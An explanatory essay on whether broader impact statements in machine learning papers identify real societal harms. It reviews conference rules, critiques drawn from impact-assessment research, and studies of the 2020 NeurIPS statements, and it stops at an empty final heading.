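# Do broader impact statements in AI papers surface real societal harms?

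## What is a broader impact statement, and what do AI conferences require?

A broader impact statement is a passage in a research paper in which the authors discuss the possible effects of their work on society. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, required one in every paper in 2020. It replaced the requirement with a questionnaire a year later, and other conferences have their own rules. Supporters hoped that having to write about the downsides of their work would make researchers take them more seriously. Critics object that authors write these statements without input from the public or the people a technology may hurt, and so may describe effects that never occur.

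Harm means damage that people or communities suffer or could suffer. An impact is an effect as an assessment describes or measures it, and the description may fit the damage well or badly. For example, a paper on a hiring tool might report the impact that the tool's error rate is three percentage points higher for women than for men. The harm is that some women do not get jobs they should have got. The three-point difference may be a good or a poor guide to how many women lose out and how seriously it affects them.

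### How a paper reaches publication

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that many of these conferences review full papers, and that researchers often rate them at least as highly as journals. They give the example of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which in 2026 received 24,661 papers from 76,159 authors and accepted 26.6% of the papers.

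Authors submit a paper to ICML without their names on it, with at most eight pages of main text. ICML aims to find three reviewers for each paper. The reviewers write comments and give scores, the authors reply, and a short discussion follows. An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, makes a recommendation. The program chairs, who run the process, make the final decision with help from senior area chairs. If the paper is accepted, its authors upload a final version that anyone can read.

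ICML papers include the statement from the first upload. It comes after the main text and before the references, and does not count toward the eight-page limit. Ordinary reviewers can therefore read it, and if they see an ethical problem anywhere in the paper, they can raise an ethics flag. This sends the paper to ethics review, where reviewers appointed by the conference judge the ethical concerns. In 2026, ICML had 17,886 ordinary reviewers and 56 ethics reviewers. If each ethics reviewer read five papers, the most that NeurIPS (2026) asks of its own, they would cover about 1% of submissions. Nearly every statement therefore depends on reviewers chosen for their technical knowledge to notice any problems before publication.

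### The proposal behind the statements

The NeurIPS rule followed a proposal from twelve computing researchers connected with the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), first posted in 2018, criticized computer scientists for habitually advertising the benefits of their research and leaving out the harms. It compared this to doctors describing a treatment's benefits and ignoring its side effects.

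They proposed that peer reviewers use their power as gatekeepers to insist that papers and grant proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors would have to support each anticipated impact with references to earlier research or reputable journalism, perhaps in a section near the end of the paper, next to the limitations. Authors would also have to name policies or further technologies that could reduce the harm. Someone inventing a new system for online piecework, for example, would have to address the very low pay common in that work, by designing the system differently or by arguing for a change in minimum wage law.

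Hecht and colleagues recognised that it is hard to define a "reasonable" impact. As a first threshold, they suggested that authors address any negative impact relevant to their paper that had already received significant media attention. This is easy to apply, but it favours well-known harms, so a statement written to that standard would more often repeat existing public concerns than identify new ones.

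Hecht and colleagues also considered research that would do more harm than good even after every mitigation. They wanted reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals for such work, since taxpayers should not pay for research that hurts them. They thought conferences should still publish the papers, with the harms disclosed, but that the research community should judge its members on their choice of projects when it decides on jobs and promotions, much as it judges plagiarists.

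They answered the objection that nobody can predict how people will use a technology by pointing out that researchers already make predictions whenever they promise benefits, and that many bad uses are foreseeable. They argued, for example, that it was obvious years in advance that driverless vehicles could disrupt the job market. They expected some authors to use boilerplate, stock text reused from paper to paper, and discouraged it, but thought even boilerplate would improve on papers that almost never considered negative impacts. It is doubtful that boilerplate would help find harms, because a sentence that fits every paper in a research area gives a reader no information about any particular paper.

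### The NeurIPS rule of 2020 and its replacement

NeurIPS gave authors short instructions. Its call for papers, quoted in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021), required a statement of the work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and told authors to cover both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count toward the page limit. For guidance, NeurIPS linked to the Hecht proposal, two unofficial writing guides and an earlier paper that ended with a similar statement. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that NeurIPS did not require authors to consult the public or the communities that a technology might harm.

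According to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), the paper template let authors say so if they thought the requirement did not apply to them. The conference's FAQ extended this option to work that was very theoretical, or so general that the authors foresaw no particular application, and suggested the wording "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." About a tenth of accepted papers used some version of this opt-out.

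NeurIPS's questions page assured authors that the conference would not reject a paper because of its broader impact statement alone, but the call for papers warned that "a submission may be rejected for ethical considerations". These policies are compatible, because a conference can reject a paper for what the research does without rejecting it for how the authors describe it. But the distinction offers little reassurance to an author deciding how frank to be. NeurIPS introduced ethics review in the same year, and Nanayakkara and colleagues think it plausible that the statements influenced which papers reviewers flagged, so describing a danger clearly may have made a paper more likely to be flagged.

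The new program chairs for 2021 reconsidered the requirement. Drawing on a survey of authors, a workshop and discussions inside and outside the field, they concluded that authors wanted "more guidance around how to perform machine learning research responsibly" (quoted by Ashurst and colleagues) and more flexibility in how to discuss it. They replaced the compulsory section with a paper checklist, a set of questions for authors about their research practice. Most concerned matters such as whether others could reproduce the results, but one was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The conference still expected authors to discuss such impacts, but let them decide where and how.

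### The rules in 2026

The three largest general machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), now each have a different rule. The table sets out their author guidelines. The NeurIPS guidelines are for 2026, and ICLR's current guidelines apply to papers submitted in September 2026 for its 2027 meeting.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
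|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Paper checklist, including a question on societal impact | Impact statement in its own section | Acknowledgement of the conference's Code of Ethics |
| Optional | A section titled "broader impacts" | Anything beyond a stock sentence, where the impacts are well established | Ethics statement of up to one page |
| Page limit | Discussion in the main text counts; the checklist does not | Statement does not count | Statement does not count |
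| How an author can opt out | Answer "N/A" and give a reason | Use the stock sentence | Leave the statement out |

ICML's requirement has stayed closest to the one NeurIPS used in 2020. It repeats that wording almost exactly, but omits the instruction to cover both good and bad outcomes, and it still refers authors to a writing guide from 2020. Authors whose work has only the familiar consequences of advancing machine learning may copy, word for word, a statement ICML provides, which says there are many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML reminds them that ethics reviewers will see the statement if someone flags the paper. ICML exempts position papers, which argue for a view about the field, because it expects the paper itself to explain the impact.

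At NeurIPS the completed checklist appears at the end of the published paper, where readers can see the answers. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026), which compares methods for predicting the time until an event such as death, includes a completed copy. The question on broader impacts now covers positive as well as negative effects, and its guidance is fuller than the conference's 2020 instructions. Under the guidance, authors should consider harms from a technology that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results, and from misuse. They should point out a negative application if there is a "direct path" to it, so a paper on better image generators should mention deepfakes, but a paper on a general method for training neural networks need not. Dening and colleagues answered "N/A" on the grounds that a benchmark study has no obvious or direct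 link to potential harms. Many of their datasets are medical, though, and a stricter reader might have wanted a sentence about patients.

ICML's *Research Ethics* contains a similar limit. Authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, data or application, but need not deal fully with "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". This spares authors from inventing far-fetched scenarios, but it also excuses much machine learning research, since a method with many possible uses rarely leads directly to any one of them. Under the press-coverage test of Hecht and colleagues, some of those papers would have had to discuss their risks.

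In 2020, authors could discuss harms in a NeurIPS paper without giving up any space. NeurIPS now counts that discussion toward the nine pages of main text, which leaves less room for experiments and proofs. Authors can move it to the supplementary material, but reviewers don't have to read that.

ICLR asks for the least. Every author must acknowledge having read its Code of Ethics, which ICLR presents as part of an effort to encourage reflection on the wider impacts of research. ICLR only recommends a written ethics statement, for authors who think their paper raises questions under the Code, such as research on human subjects, privacy or potentially harmful applications. It does require a statement on the use of AI tools. Its review process is more open, however. During the discussion period, anyone with an account can comment on a paper under their own name, so a person outside the field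 could in principle raise a harm that the authors missed.

NeurIPS and ICML include a question about broader impacts on their review forms. ICML asks whether the authors have "adequately discussed the limitations and potential negative societal impact of their work". The NeurIPS question refers to limitations and "implications". Both conferences tell reviewers to reward rather than punish authors for being open about negative impacts, and both list "unaddressed ethical considerations" among the reasons for the lowest score. ICLR encourages reviewers to raise possible violations of its Code of Ethics.

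NeurIPS asks reviewers to flag a paper for ethics review only if the concern would justify rejection once confirmed, so a vague statement will not normally lead to one. Reviewers should still report a clear omission to the area chair, which may lead to a request for revision or a rejection. NeurIPS gives the example of a paper that fails to discuss dual use, the potential for the same method to serve both legitimate and harmful ends. At both NeurIPS and ICML, ethics reviewers only advise, but the program chairs can in extreme cases reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality.

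### Three things a statement might achieve

A conference might want a statement to make authors reflect on the consequences of their work, to inform readers about harms they would otherwise overlook, or to change the research, so that a team picks another project, adds a safeguard or holds back a dataset. Hecht and colleagues hoped for all three. NeurIPS never made clear which of these it wanted in 2020. Nanayakkara and colleagues found the organisers' intentions ambiguous, so they took their criteria from the Hecht proposal.

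Authors could think about harms, inform readers about them, or change their research because of them, and any one of these could happen without the others. An author could worry for weeks about a face recognition method but, wary of reviewers, include only a stock sentence that leaves readers no better informed. Another could copy an accurate list of harms from an earlier paper, which would help readers but take hardly any thought. A team could describe precisely how fraudsters might use its model and release the model anyway. Another team could decide against releasing a dataset and leave that decision out of its statement.

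Each aim needs its own evidence. Surveys and interviews can help show whether authors reflected. Finding out whether research changed requires comparing drafts or asking about projects that authors altered or gave up. Finding out whether statements inform readers about real harms requires comparing authors' predictions with the harms people later suffered. Counting the topics that authors mention is only a first step, because an author can mention privacy in every paper and still be wrong about who loses it and how.

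Nanayakkara and colleagues take their definition of an ethics tool from the ethicists Moula and Sandin, who describe it as a practical method or conceptual framework that helps its users deliberate and reach "an ethically informed judgement or decision". By this definition, the user of a broader impact statement is primarily its author. A statement could therefore succeed as an ethics tool by making one researcher think harder, and still be a poor guide to the harms that other people will face.

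## Why might statements written without public engagement describe unlikely harms?

The main argument against leaving authors to judge harms alone comes from research on a related practice, algorithmic impact assessments, which are structured accounts of the likely effects of a particular algorithmic system. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues draw lessons for these assessments from how impact assessment works in fields such as environmental protection and human rights. They do not discuss conference papers, so we cannot assume that their argument applies unchanged to a few paragraphs at the end of a paper, or that it shows the harms described there to be unlikely.

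### Impacts stand in for harms

An environmental assessment of a factory by a river might estimate its impact as the difference in the level of a pollutant in the water with and without the factory. The harms are illness, inedible crops and a river that people no longer enjoy. Metcalf and colleagues call impacts proxies for harms. They point out that assessors cannot observe even impacts directly, because measuring them requires a comparison with a world without the factory.

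Working out how a pollutant harms people takes several kinds of knowledge. A chemist can trace how a toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician knows what it does to the body, and a developmental psychologist knows how children exposed to it learn. Without that knowledge, regulators can keep the impact within limits and still leave people hurt. Metcalf and colleagues give the example of lead, which researchers found had affected children's thinking and behaviour at exposure levels once considered permissible.

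Assessors also tend to measure what they already have the tools to measure. The same five researchers note in a companion paper, *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021), that a building project's effect on a city's tax base is easier to estimate than its effect on a neighbourhood's sense of community. In machine learning, the best-developed measures compare how a system treats different demographic groups, and American researchers have mostly compared the groups that employment discrimination law protects. Metcalf and colleagues consider such measures essential, but expect an assessment that relies on them alone to miss every harm that has no metric.

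### An account needs someone who can demand changes

Metcalf and colleagues take their definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. It requires an actor, who gives an account of the impacts, and a forum, which can question the account and demand changes. The actor and forum need a settled relationship and agreed criteria, and the account must have consequences. In American environmental law, the actor is the developer and the forum is a government agency that can make the developer change the project.

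Human rights assessments usually don't separate the actor from the forum that judges it, because the company that commissions an assessment also reads it and decides which findings to act on. Defenders of the practice answer that the public is also a forum, since it can boycott or shame the company. Metcalf and colleagues think self-assessment is better than nothing, but they worry that organisations that judge their own assessments will gradually set their own standard for what is adequate, until the assessment becomes a formality.

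Outsiders sometimes get results without any formal power, which weakens the claim that only a forum with formal powers can bring about change. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and others tested commercial systems that analyse faces and found them least accurate on darker-skinned women. A follow-up a year later found significantly less bias in the audited systems than in comparable unaudited ones. But the auditors could test products already on sale and embarrass named companies, which someone reading a paper about a new method usually cannot do.

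### The assessor's regress

A company cannot use an assessment to confirm that the same assessment found all the important harms. It would need a list of those harms to check against, and the way to get such a list is to carry out another assessment, which would raise the same question. Metcalf and colleagues call this the assessor's regress. It resembles a problem that the sociologist Harry Collins described in science, where researchers trust a result because a good instrument produced it, and trust the instrument because it produces the right results.

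Metcalf and colleagues propose bringing together people with different knowledge, in a forum they all accept as legitimate, to agree on whether the assessment covers enough. They argue that no one party could settle this alone, because regulators lack technical access and close contact with the communities concerned, companies would be assessing their own work, and independent auditors cannot see how a system was designed. Affected people are often the leading experts on the harms they regularly face and how to avoid them, and Metcalf and colleagues say organisers should pay them for that expertise.

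Agreement on a list of harms settles the dispute over what belongs on it, but doesn't prove the list complete, since everyone involved may have missed the same harm. Metcalf and colleagues accept that no assessment can foresee every harm. Checking the list is easier once a system is in use, because complaints, lawsuits and injuries appear whether or not an assessor predicted them. According to Watkins and colleagues, supporters of assessment after release also argue that the impacts hardest to predict are likely to matter most. Authors write broader impact statements before most uses of their work exist, so they have little such evidence to check their predictions against. Affected people are also at a disadvantage at that stage, because the harms they know are those of tools they have already encountered.

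### Facebook in Myanmar

Metcalf and colleagues illustrate the gap between impact and harm with two cases. In one, Facebook commissioned the non-profit consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) in 2018 to assess the platform's effects on human rights in Myanmar. About 650,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, had fled to Bangladesh, and the UN's human rights chief strongly suspected acts of genocide. Critics accused Facebook of playing a key role in the conflict, because people had used it to spread hatred.

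Metcalf and colleagues object that the assessors turned these events into impacts on abstract rights. For example, the assessors listed the risk that accounts spreading hate speech "may not be identified and removed" under the right to security. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the assessors' report contains the word "genocide" only twice and never mentions the refugee crisis.

BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) supports much of this criticism. Its security section describes the people at risk only as groups, such as women, minorities and political activists. BSR judged that Facebook was "linked" to the danger through its users' behaviour but did not cause or contribute to it. BSR also said it was not investigating past violations and that its priorities concerned the future.

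However, the case does not show what happens when assessors consult nobody or predict far-fetched harms. BSR staff visited Myanmar twice and consulted around 60 potentially affected people and other interested parties, including human rights defenders and local organisations. The staff rated the security risks as highly likely because the same things had happened before and were still happening. Because users in Myanmar often copied and pasted posts instead of pressing the "share" button, interviewees suggested that Facebook search for pasted copies of harmful posts.

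BSR noted that civil society organisations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012. These organisations could not make the company act, which was a bigger problem than a lack of information. Facebook paid for the assessment and would decide what to do about its recommendations, although BSR kept editorial control. Facebook (2018) called the assessment independent and published it, and Metcalf and colleagues describe its publication as unusual. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the assessment "anodyne" and contrasted it with the scrutiny Facebook had received from UN investigators.

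Facebook banned the commander-in-chief of Myanmar's armed forces, along with 19 other people and organisations. Metcalf and colleagues credit the ban to both public pressure and the assessment. But Facebook acted in August 2018, before BSR had finished the assessment, so the published findings cannot have been the reason. The case does more to show that a company needs an outside body with power over it than to show that consultation makes predictions more accurate.

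### The Allegheny child-welfare score

The other case, which involves no impact assessment, began in 2015, when the child-welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, asked for proposals for a tool to help it direct resources to children at risk of severe harm. The resulting system helped staff decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate in person. It used public records on mental health, criminal justice, education and earlier contact with the office, sometimes covering several generations of a family. It predicted whether someone would refer the child to the office again if staff did not investigate, and whether the child would end up in foster care if they did.

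Metcalf and colleagues draw on the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who pointed out that neither a second referral nor a foster placement is itself harm to a child. A second referral means somebody has reported the family again, and a foster placement means the authorities have removed the child. If nobody reports a child's abuse, neither may ever happen. A family with a hostile neighbour might have several referrals and no abuse.

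Eubanks also argued that the score could cause harm because it was based on the records of a system that had treated families unfairly, and so predicted what the same unfair system would do next. Metcalf and colleagues warn that treating such scores as neutral measures in an impact assessment would put another layer of proxies between officials and the families they deal with.

A tool could predict both events perfectly and still fail to identify which children were being hurt. The mistake would be in the choice of what to predict, so greater accuracy would not correct it. Authors would make the same mistake if they treated a hiring tool's error gap as the harm.

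### From assessments to conference statements

Nanayakkara and colleagues apply this reasoning to NeurIPS. Authors could write their statements without engaging the public, so they might discuss impacts in the abstract that are not "likely to be realized". Nanayakkara and colleagues therefore suggest using the statements as one tool among several. Their phrase about likelihood goes beyond Metcalf and colleagues, who warn that assessments may become "an abstract exercise" that fails to account for the harms systems cause in practice. Set out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

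1. Authors describe impacts, which are proxies for harms.
2. A proxy stays close to a harm only if people who know that harm help to choose and check it.
3. Conferences do not require authors to involve such people.
4. Authors therefore often cannot tell whether the impacts they describe match real harms.
5. So some of the harms they describe are unlikely to occur.

Statements written without public engagement might describe unlikely harms, but this does not follow from the rest of the argument. Authors who do not know how a technology hurts people might predict harms that never happen, but they might just as easily overlook real harms or describe them badly. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) discusses the NeurIPS requirement and identifies "failures of imagination" as a key obstacle to anticipating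 risks. A person who lacks imagination seems more likely to leave harms out than to invent them. Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed what authors wrote, not whether it came true, so their study does not show which error is more common.

Some of the premises also apply to papers more strongly than others. The problem with proxies is probably worse for a paper than for a working system, because a paper often has no fixed use. Even finished products can be put to new uses. Watkins and colleagues give the example of credit scores, which were designed to help financial institutions resell debt and now affect who can rent a home and what people pay for insurance. A method described in a paper may end up in dozens of products, combined with other people's data and code, and its inventors may never hear of most of them. Some NeurIPS authors wrote in their statements that the consequences would depend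 on the use case, or that the consequences of theoretical work were hard to foresee.

One advantage conferences have over the arrangement in Myanmar is that authors do not have the final say on their own statements. But a conference has power only over the paper, so it cannot order a landlord to stop using a tenant-screening tool built from it. Most reviewers also share the authors' profession and are likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge.

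The call for consultation is the hardest part to transfer. Researchers who predict foster placements from county records know to ask parents, caseworkers and people who grew up in care, but researchers who develop a faster way to train neural networks don't know whom to ask. They could choose a plausible application and consult the people it would affect, but that choice would rest on the guess that the consultation was meant to test. If they guess that employers will use their method, and border police use it instead, they will have talked to the wrong people. This is the assessor's regress again, since authors need to know the harms to find the people who could tell them about those harms.

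Watkins and colleagues see a similar difficulty even for working systems, whose harms may be spread thinly over people who live far apart. They quote the philosopher John Dewey on how hard it is for a "scattered, mobile and manifold public" to recognise itself and express its interests. They also warn that consultation can do damage, because organisers may stage it to look caring, draw vulnerable people into harmful projects or expose their weaknesses to those who would exploit them. People can also take part without gaining any power over the outcome.

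The critique is therefore strongest against papers with a definite application, where the authors could have asked people but did not. For a paper on a general method or a theorem, it is a good reason to doubt that the statement is complete, but a weaker reason to blame the authors for not consulting anyone. Whether consultation would have led them to describe more likely harms remains an empirical question.

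### Vague and improbable are different faults

Critics often treat vagueness and improbability as the same flaw in these statements. A statement is vague if readers cannot tell who would be hurt, how, or what would count as the prediction coming true. In a paper on forecasting electricity demand, for example, "This work could have negative consequences if misused" would be vague. "An attacker could feed the system false readings and black out an entire region" would be specific but probably unlikely. "Forecasts will be worse in districts with few smart meters, so those districts will have more power cuts" would be specific and could well happen.

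Adding detail makes a prediction more useful but can only lower its probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that landlords will use a new ranking method to screen tenants and, if they do, a 50% chance that it will wrongly turn away disabled applicants more often than others. The chance of both is 10%. The sentence "this method could treat some people unfairly" is far more likely to come true, because it covers that outcome and many others. Critics who want concrete predictions must therefore accept that more of them will be wrong. Criticizing the vaguest statements for describing unlikely harms also makes little sense, since almost any bad outcome would make them true.

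Vagueness and improbability need different remedies. Authors can often fix vagueness on their own by writing down who would be hurt and how. To judge how likely a harm is, they need evidence of how often such things happen, such as records of past incidents. Affected people can help with both, but they may be better at describing a harm than at estimating how common it is. For example, a family wrongly turned down by a landlord can explain how the rejection affected them, but someone has to count cases to find out how many families this happens to.

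An unlikely harm may also belong in a statement if it is severe enough. People often compare risks by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. On that measure, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths is as bad as the certain loss of ten lives. BSR ranked the risks in Myanmar by severity and considered likelihood separately. It judged severity by how many people would suffer, how badly, and whether a remedy could restore them to their earlier position. So showing that most of the harms in a statement were unlikely would not show that the authors were wrong to include them.

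Almost any paper could lead to a catastrophe through a long enough chain of events, so severity alone cannot justify a warning. The author should at least describe the chain and give a rough idea of how likely it is. Otherwise, the doubt about "speculative fiction" that Nanayakkara and colleagues raise at the end of their paper seems fair. Space and attention are also limited, so a dramatic scenario can crowd out ordinary harms, such as wrongly refused benefits, that fall on people with little influence.

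Public engagement matters even if it doesn't improve predictions. Watkins and colleagues argue that deciding what counts as an impact is an ethical choice, because it puts some communities' concerns ahead of others'. Authors who consult nobody make that choice alone. They could estimate every probability correctly and still rank the harms in a way the people affected would reject.

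## What did authors write when NeurIPS made the statement compulsory in 2020?

Most authors wrote roughly one paragraph. They raised bias and privacy far more often than jobs or the environment, and few indicated when an impact might occur. Most of the evidence comes from two studies of the published statements. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of them and recorded what the authors wrote about, which makes their study the better guide to what authors meant. Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 and measured them, mostly with software, which allows comparisons between research areas.

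### How much authors wrote

Statements in the full collection averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. Most were shorter than the 191-word example NeurIPS had pointed authors to.

To count opt-outs, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and read the other 361 statements themselves. They classed 185 as opt-outs, the one in ten mentioned earlier. Some statements were hard to classify. *AI Broader Impact Statements*, a web page from Stanford's human-computer interaction group that reproduces ten of the NeurIPS statements, includes one from a team working on a problem that dates back to 1933. The team expected no new impacts "that are not well understood by now", which could be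 a polite refusal or a sincere judgement. Ashurst and colleagues found 74 ambiguous statements and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. Counting all 74 would raise the rate to 11%, and counting none would lower it to 7%, so these decisions don't change the rough figure much.

Opt-out rates varied widely by research area. NeurIPS had told authors they could decline if their work was very theoretical, but only a quarter of theory authors opted out. The rate was 24% in optimization, the study of how to find the best settings for a model, 2% in applications, and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. Areas with more opt-outs also tended to have shorter statements, with averages ranging from 117 words in theory to 211 in social aspects.

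Among the applied papers, statements averaged 265 words in health and 166 in computer vision. The computer vision figure is slightly below the conference average, which is surprising because the field is behind face recognition and many image generators. But Ashurst and colleagues warn that length is not a measure of content or quality. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked at American institutions and 135 in papers from Chinese institutions. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that this gap may partly reflect how easily authors write in English.

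Two-thirds of the papers in the collection had at least one author at a North American institution, and 13% had one at Google. Ten papers had an author in South America and three had one in Africa, so people working on those continents had almost no part in deciding which harms the statements covered.

### Which subjects they raised

Nanayakkara and colleagues used thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages of text and group the labels into themes. The first author read the statements in random order, and the co-authors cross-checked the results. They stopped after 300 statements, when further reading no longer produced new themes. Because the order was random, the percentages should be fair estimates for the whole conference, although a figure such as 24% could be off by four or five points by chance.

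| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Interpretability (whether people can understand how a system works) | 10% |
| Labour | 6.3% |

The shares overlap, since an author could raise several themes. They also count dangers and benefits together. For example, two of the statements Stanford HCI reproduces are about bias. In one, the authors warn that their training method could introduce "unwanted bias" into a system. In the other, the authors report that their algorithm can reduce unfairness when the data contain more errors for some demographic groups than for others.

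The gap between efficiency and labour is probably partly a matter of framing, because a tool that saves hours of work may also take that work away from someone. A medical imaging paper in the same collection says an expert usually needs 1.5 to 2 hours to mark the lesions on one multiple sclerosis patient's scans, and presents automation as a way to save time and money. Another paper describes product design as labour-intensive and offers a method to help with it. Neither statement discusses what automation would mean for the people now paid to do this work, though it might not hurt them if, for example, it frees radiologists to see more patients.

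Word counts from the full collection show a similar pattern. Ashurst and colleagues listed the 30 most frequent words that they judged related to societal impacts. "Bias" and "biases" together appeared 641 times, "privacy" 403 times, "fairness" 243 times and "safety" 202 times. No word for jobs, energy or the environment made the list. Some of these totals probably overstate social concern, because the words also have technical meanings. "Bias" can refer to a statistical error unrelated to discrimination, and "adversarial", which appeared 296 times, is part of the name of a common type of image generator.

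Hecht and colleagues had suggested that authors begin with harms that had already received significant media attention, as bias and privacy had by 2020. How often a theme appears is therefore a better guide to which problems machine learning researchers already recognised than to how much damage each problem does.

### Who would be affected, when, and who should act

Nanayakkara and colleagues also recorded how specific the authors were. Authors named who would be affected in 64.3% of the 300 statements, named who should address the consequences in 24%, and gave a timeframe in 10.3%. Checking a prediction later would require knowing both who would be affected and when, and at most 31 statements included both.

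Authors may also have had different time periods in mind without saying so. Ashurst and colleagues found that some considered only immediate impacts, such as those in the next six months, and some considered only entirely new impacts. Others wrote about the effect on their technical field, or about whether other researchers could reproduce the results. A missing harm might therefore mean that the authors thought it unlikely, or that they thought NeurIPS had asked about something else.

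Naming who is affected is also easier than naming who is harmed. Boyarskaya and colleagues examined the statements in 35 accepted papers that were online before a 2020 workshop deadline. They found that some authors treated "benefits" as benefits to companies or governments, and "harms" as obstacles to using the technology. Some considered harm only in connection with war, government or mass disaster, which left out ordinary damage to individuals. Others called their systems "secure" or "reliable" without saying for whom.

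Boyarskaya and colleagues quote a paper by Hu and colleagues as an example of both good and bad practice. Hu and colleagues considered the research community, engineers and society separately, which Boyarskaya and colleagues found encouraging. But the risk they described was that an engineer might deliberately misuse the algorithm and harm "the performance of the designed system", which is harm to software rather than to people. A researcher who scored statements only on whether they named affected groups would probably give this one full marks.

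One team gave the more useful example of people who earn money by reviewing and labelling data on crowdsourcing sites, and who might lose out because of the team's method. These workers neither build nor buy the system, and a reader could ask them whether they share the concern.

Boyarskaya and colleagues gave no counts for the patterns they described, and authors who post their papers early may differ from other authors. Some authors may also have revised their statements before publication. The study is good evidence that these weaknesses occurred, but it doesn't establish how common they were.

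### Were the statements too positive?

NeurIPS told authors to discuss both good and bad outcomes. To see whether they did, Ashurst and colleagues used WordNet, a database of relations between English words, to list synonyms for "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation", and counted how often they appeared. In the average statement, synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. The gap was proportionally wider between synonyms for "strength", which appeared 1.3 times, and synonyms for "limitation", which appeared 0.6 times. Only 37% of statements contained any synonym for "limitation".

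Ashurst and colleagues call these counts "a crude proxy". A sentence saying that a method could help doctors find tumours describes a benefit but may contain no synonym for "positive", which would make the statement look less positive than it was. Other errors could make statements look more positive than they were. A "false positive" in a medical test is bad for the patient, and a "positive definite matrix" is a mathematical object. One list might also contain more everyday words than another. The difference between 4.6 and 3.6 is small enough that such errors could account for much of it.

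Nanayakkara and colleagues read the statements and found that some authors left out negative impacts, some said there were none, and some mentioned them only briefly. Boyarskaya and colleagues found authors who used the statement as a "sales pitch" or assumed that a technical advance would be good for society. One team wrote in its statement that the benefit of research like its own "far outweighs" the risks. Another was certain that a failure of its method could confuse researchers or engineers but would have no negative consequences for society.

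Of the ten statements that Stanford HCI reproduces, only three describe how the work could hurt people. A paper on quantum computing gives as a drawback that its algorithm would be hard to run on existing machines. An author could therefore follow the instruction to discuss a negative side without considering society at all. Stanford HCI chose the ten statements to demonstrate a text-analysis tool, so they may not be typical.

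### A concrete statement and an abstract one

Nanayakkara and colleagues quote two statements worth comparing because both come from papers on general methods. *Flexible mean field variational inference using mixtures of non-overlapping exponential families* (Spence, 2020) presents a quick way to approximate statistical models in which most effects are zero. One application was polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait or disease. *Noise2Same* (Xie, Wang and Ji, 2020) trains neural networks to remove noise, such as graininess, from images without clean images to learn from.

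Spence wrote that the paper's main contribution was theoretical and that its impact would depend on how people used the theorems. Many authors with theoretical papers stopped there. Spence also explained that most genetic studies look at people of European ancestry, so polygenic scores are more accurate for them. As doctors begin to use the scores, differences in health between ancestry groups could grow. Spence added that the method works equally well on data from any group, so more diverse genetic data would reduce the problem.

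Xie and colleagues spent most of their statement on benefits to photographers, computer vision and microscopy. In the last sentence, they wrote that a failure of their method could lead to "biases or failures" in the many tasks and applications that may be built on denoising.

The table codes the main harm in each statement.

| | Polygenic scores | Image denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Medical care that uses the scores | Research and computer vision tasks that use the method |
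| Affected group | People without European ancestry | None named |
| Causal path | Genetic studies mostly cover people of European ancestry, so the scores are less accurate for others, and health gaps may widen | The method fails, so the tasks that depend on it fail or become biased |
| Timeframe | None, except that it would happen as clinics adopt the scores | None |

A researcher could test Spence's prediction by comparing how accurate the scores are for different ancestry groups, then checking whether patients in the groups with less accurate scores received worse care. The denoising sentence is too vague to test this way.

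Xie and colleagues could have written something more specific. They tested their method on microscope images of flatworms and wrote that good denoising could remove the need to capture high-quality images directly. But a network might erase a faint structure or invent one, and a biologist who had skipped the high-quality image might not notice, with nothing to compare the result against. If someone used the method on medical scans, the missing structure could be a tumour.

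The abstract statement is also longer, at about 215 words against 170, so a study that measured effort by length would rank the two in the wrong order. Coding by theme would not separate them reliably either, because both could be counted as mentioning bias.

Spence's warning was concrete but not new. Spence cited earlier research for it, and the unequal accuracy comes from the genetic data that scientists had collected, whatever method they use to analyse them. The statement was still worth writing, because it brought a known harm to the attention of machine learning researchers who might not read about genetics.

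A few authors tested their own systems. One team in the Stanford HCI collection had built an image-editing tool and worried that people would pass off its output as real photographs. The team ran an existing detector on its images, and it caught more than 90% of them on average, but the team warned that detectors can do worse on compressed or rescanned pictures. The team did not identify who might be deceived or how it would harm them, but it did report a measurement, which neither Spence nor Xie and colleagues did for the harms they described.

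### What authors wrote before the requirement

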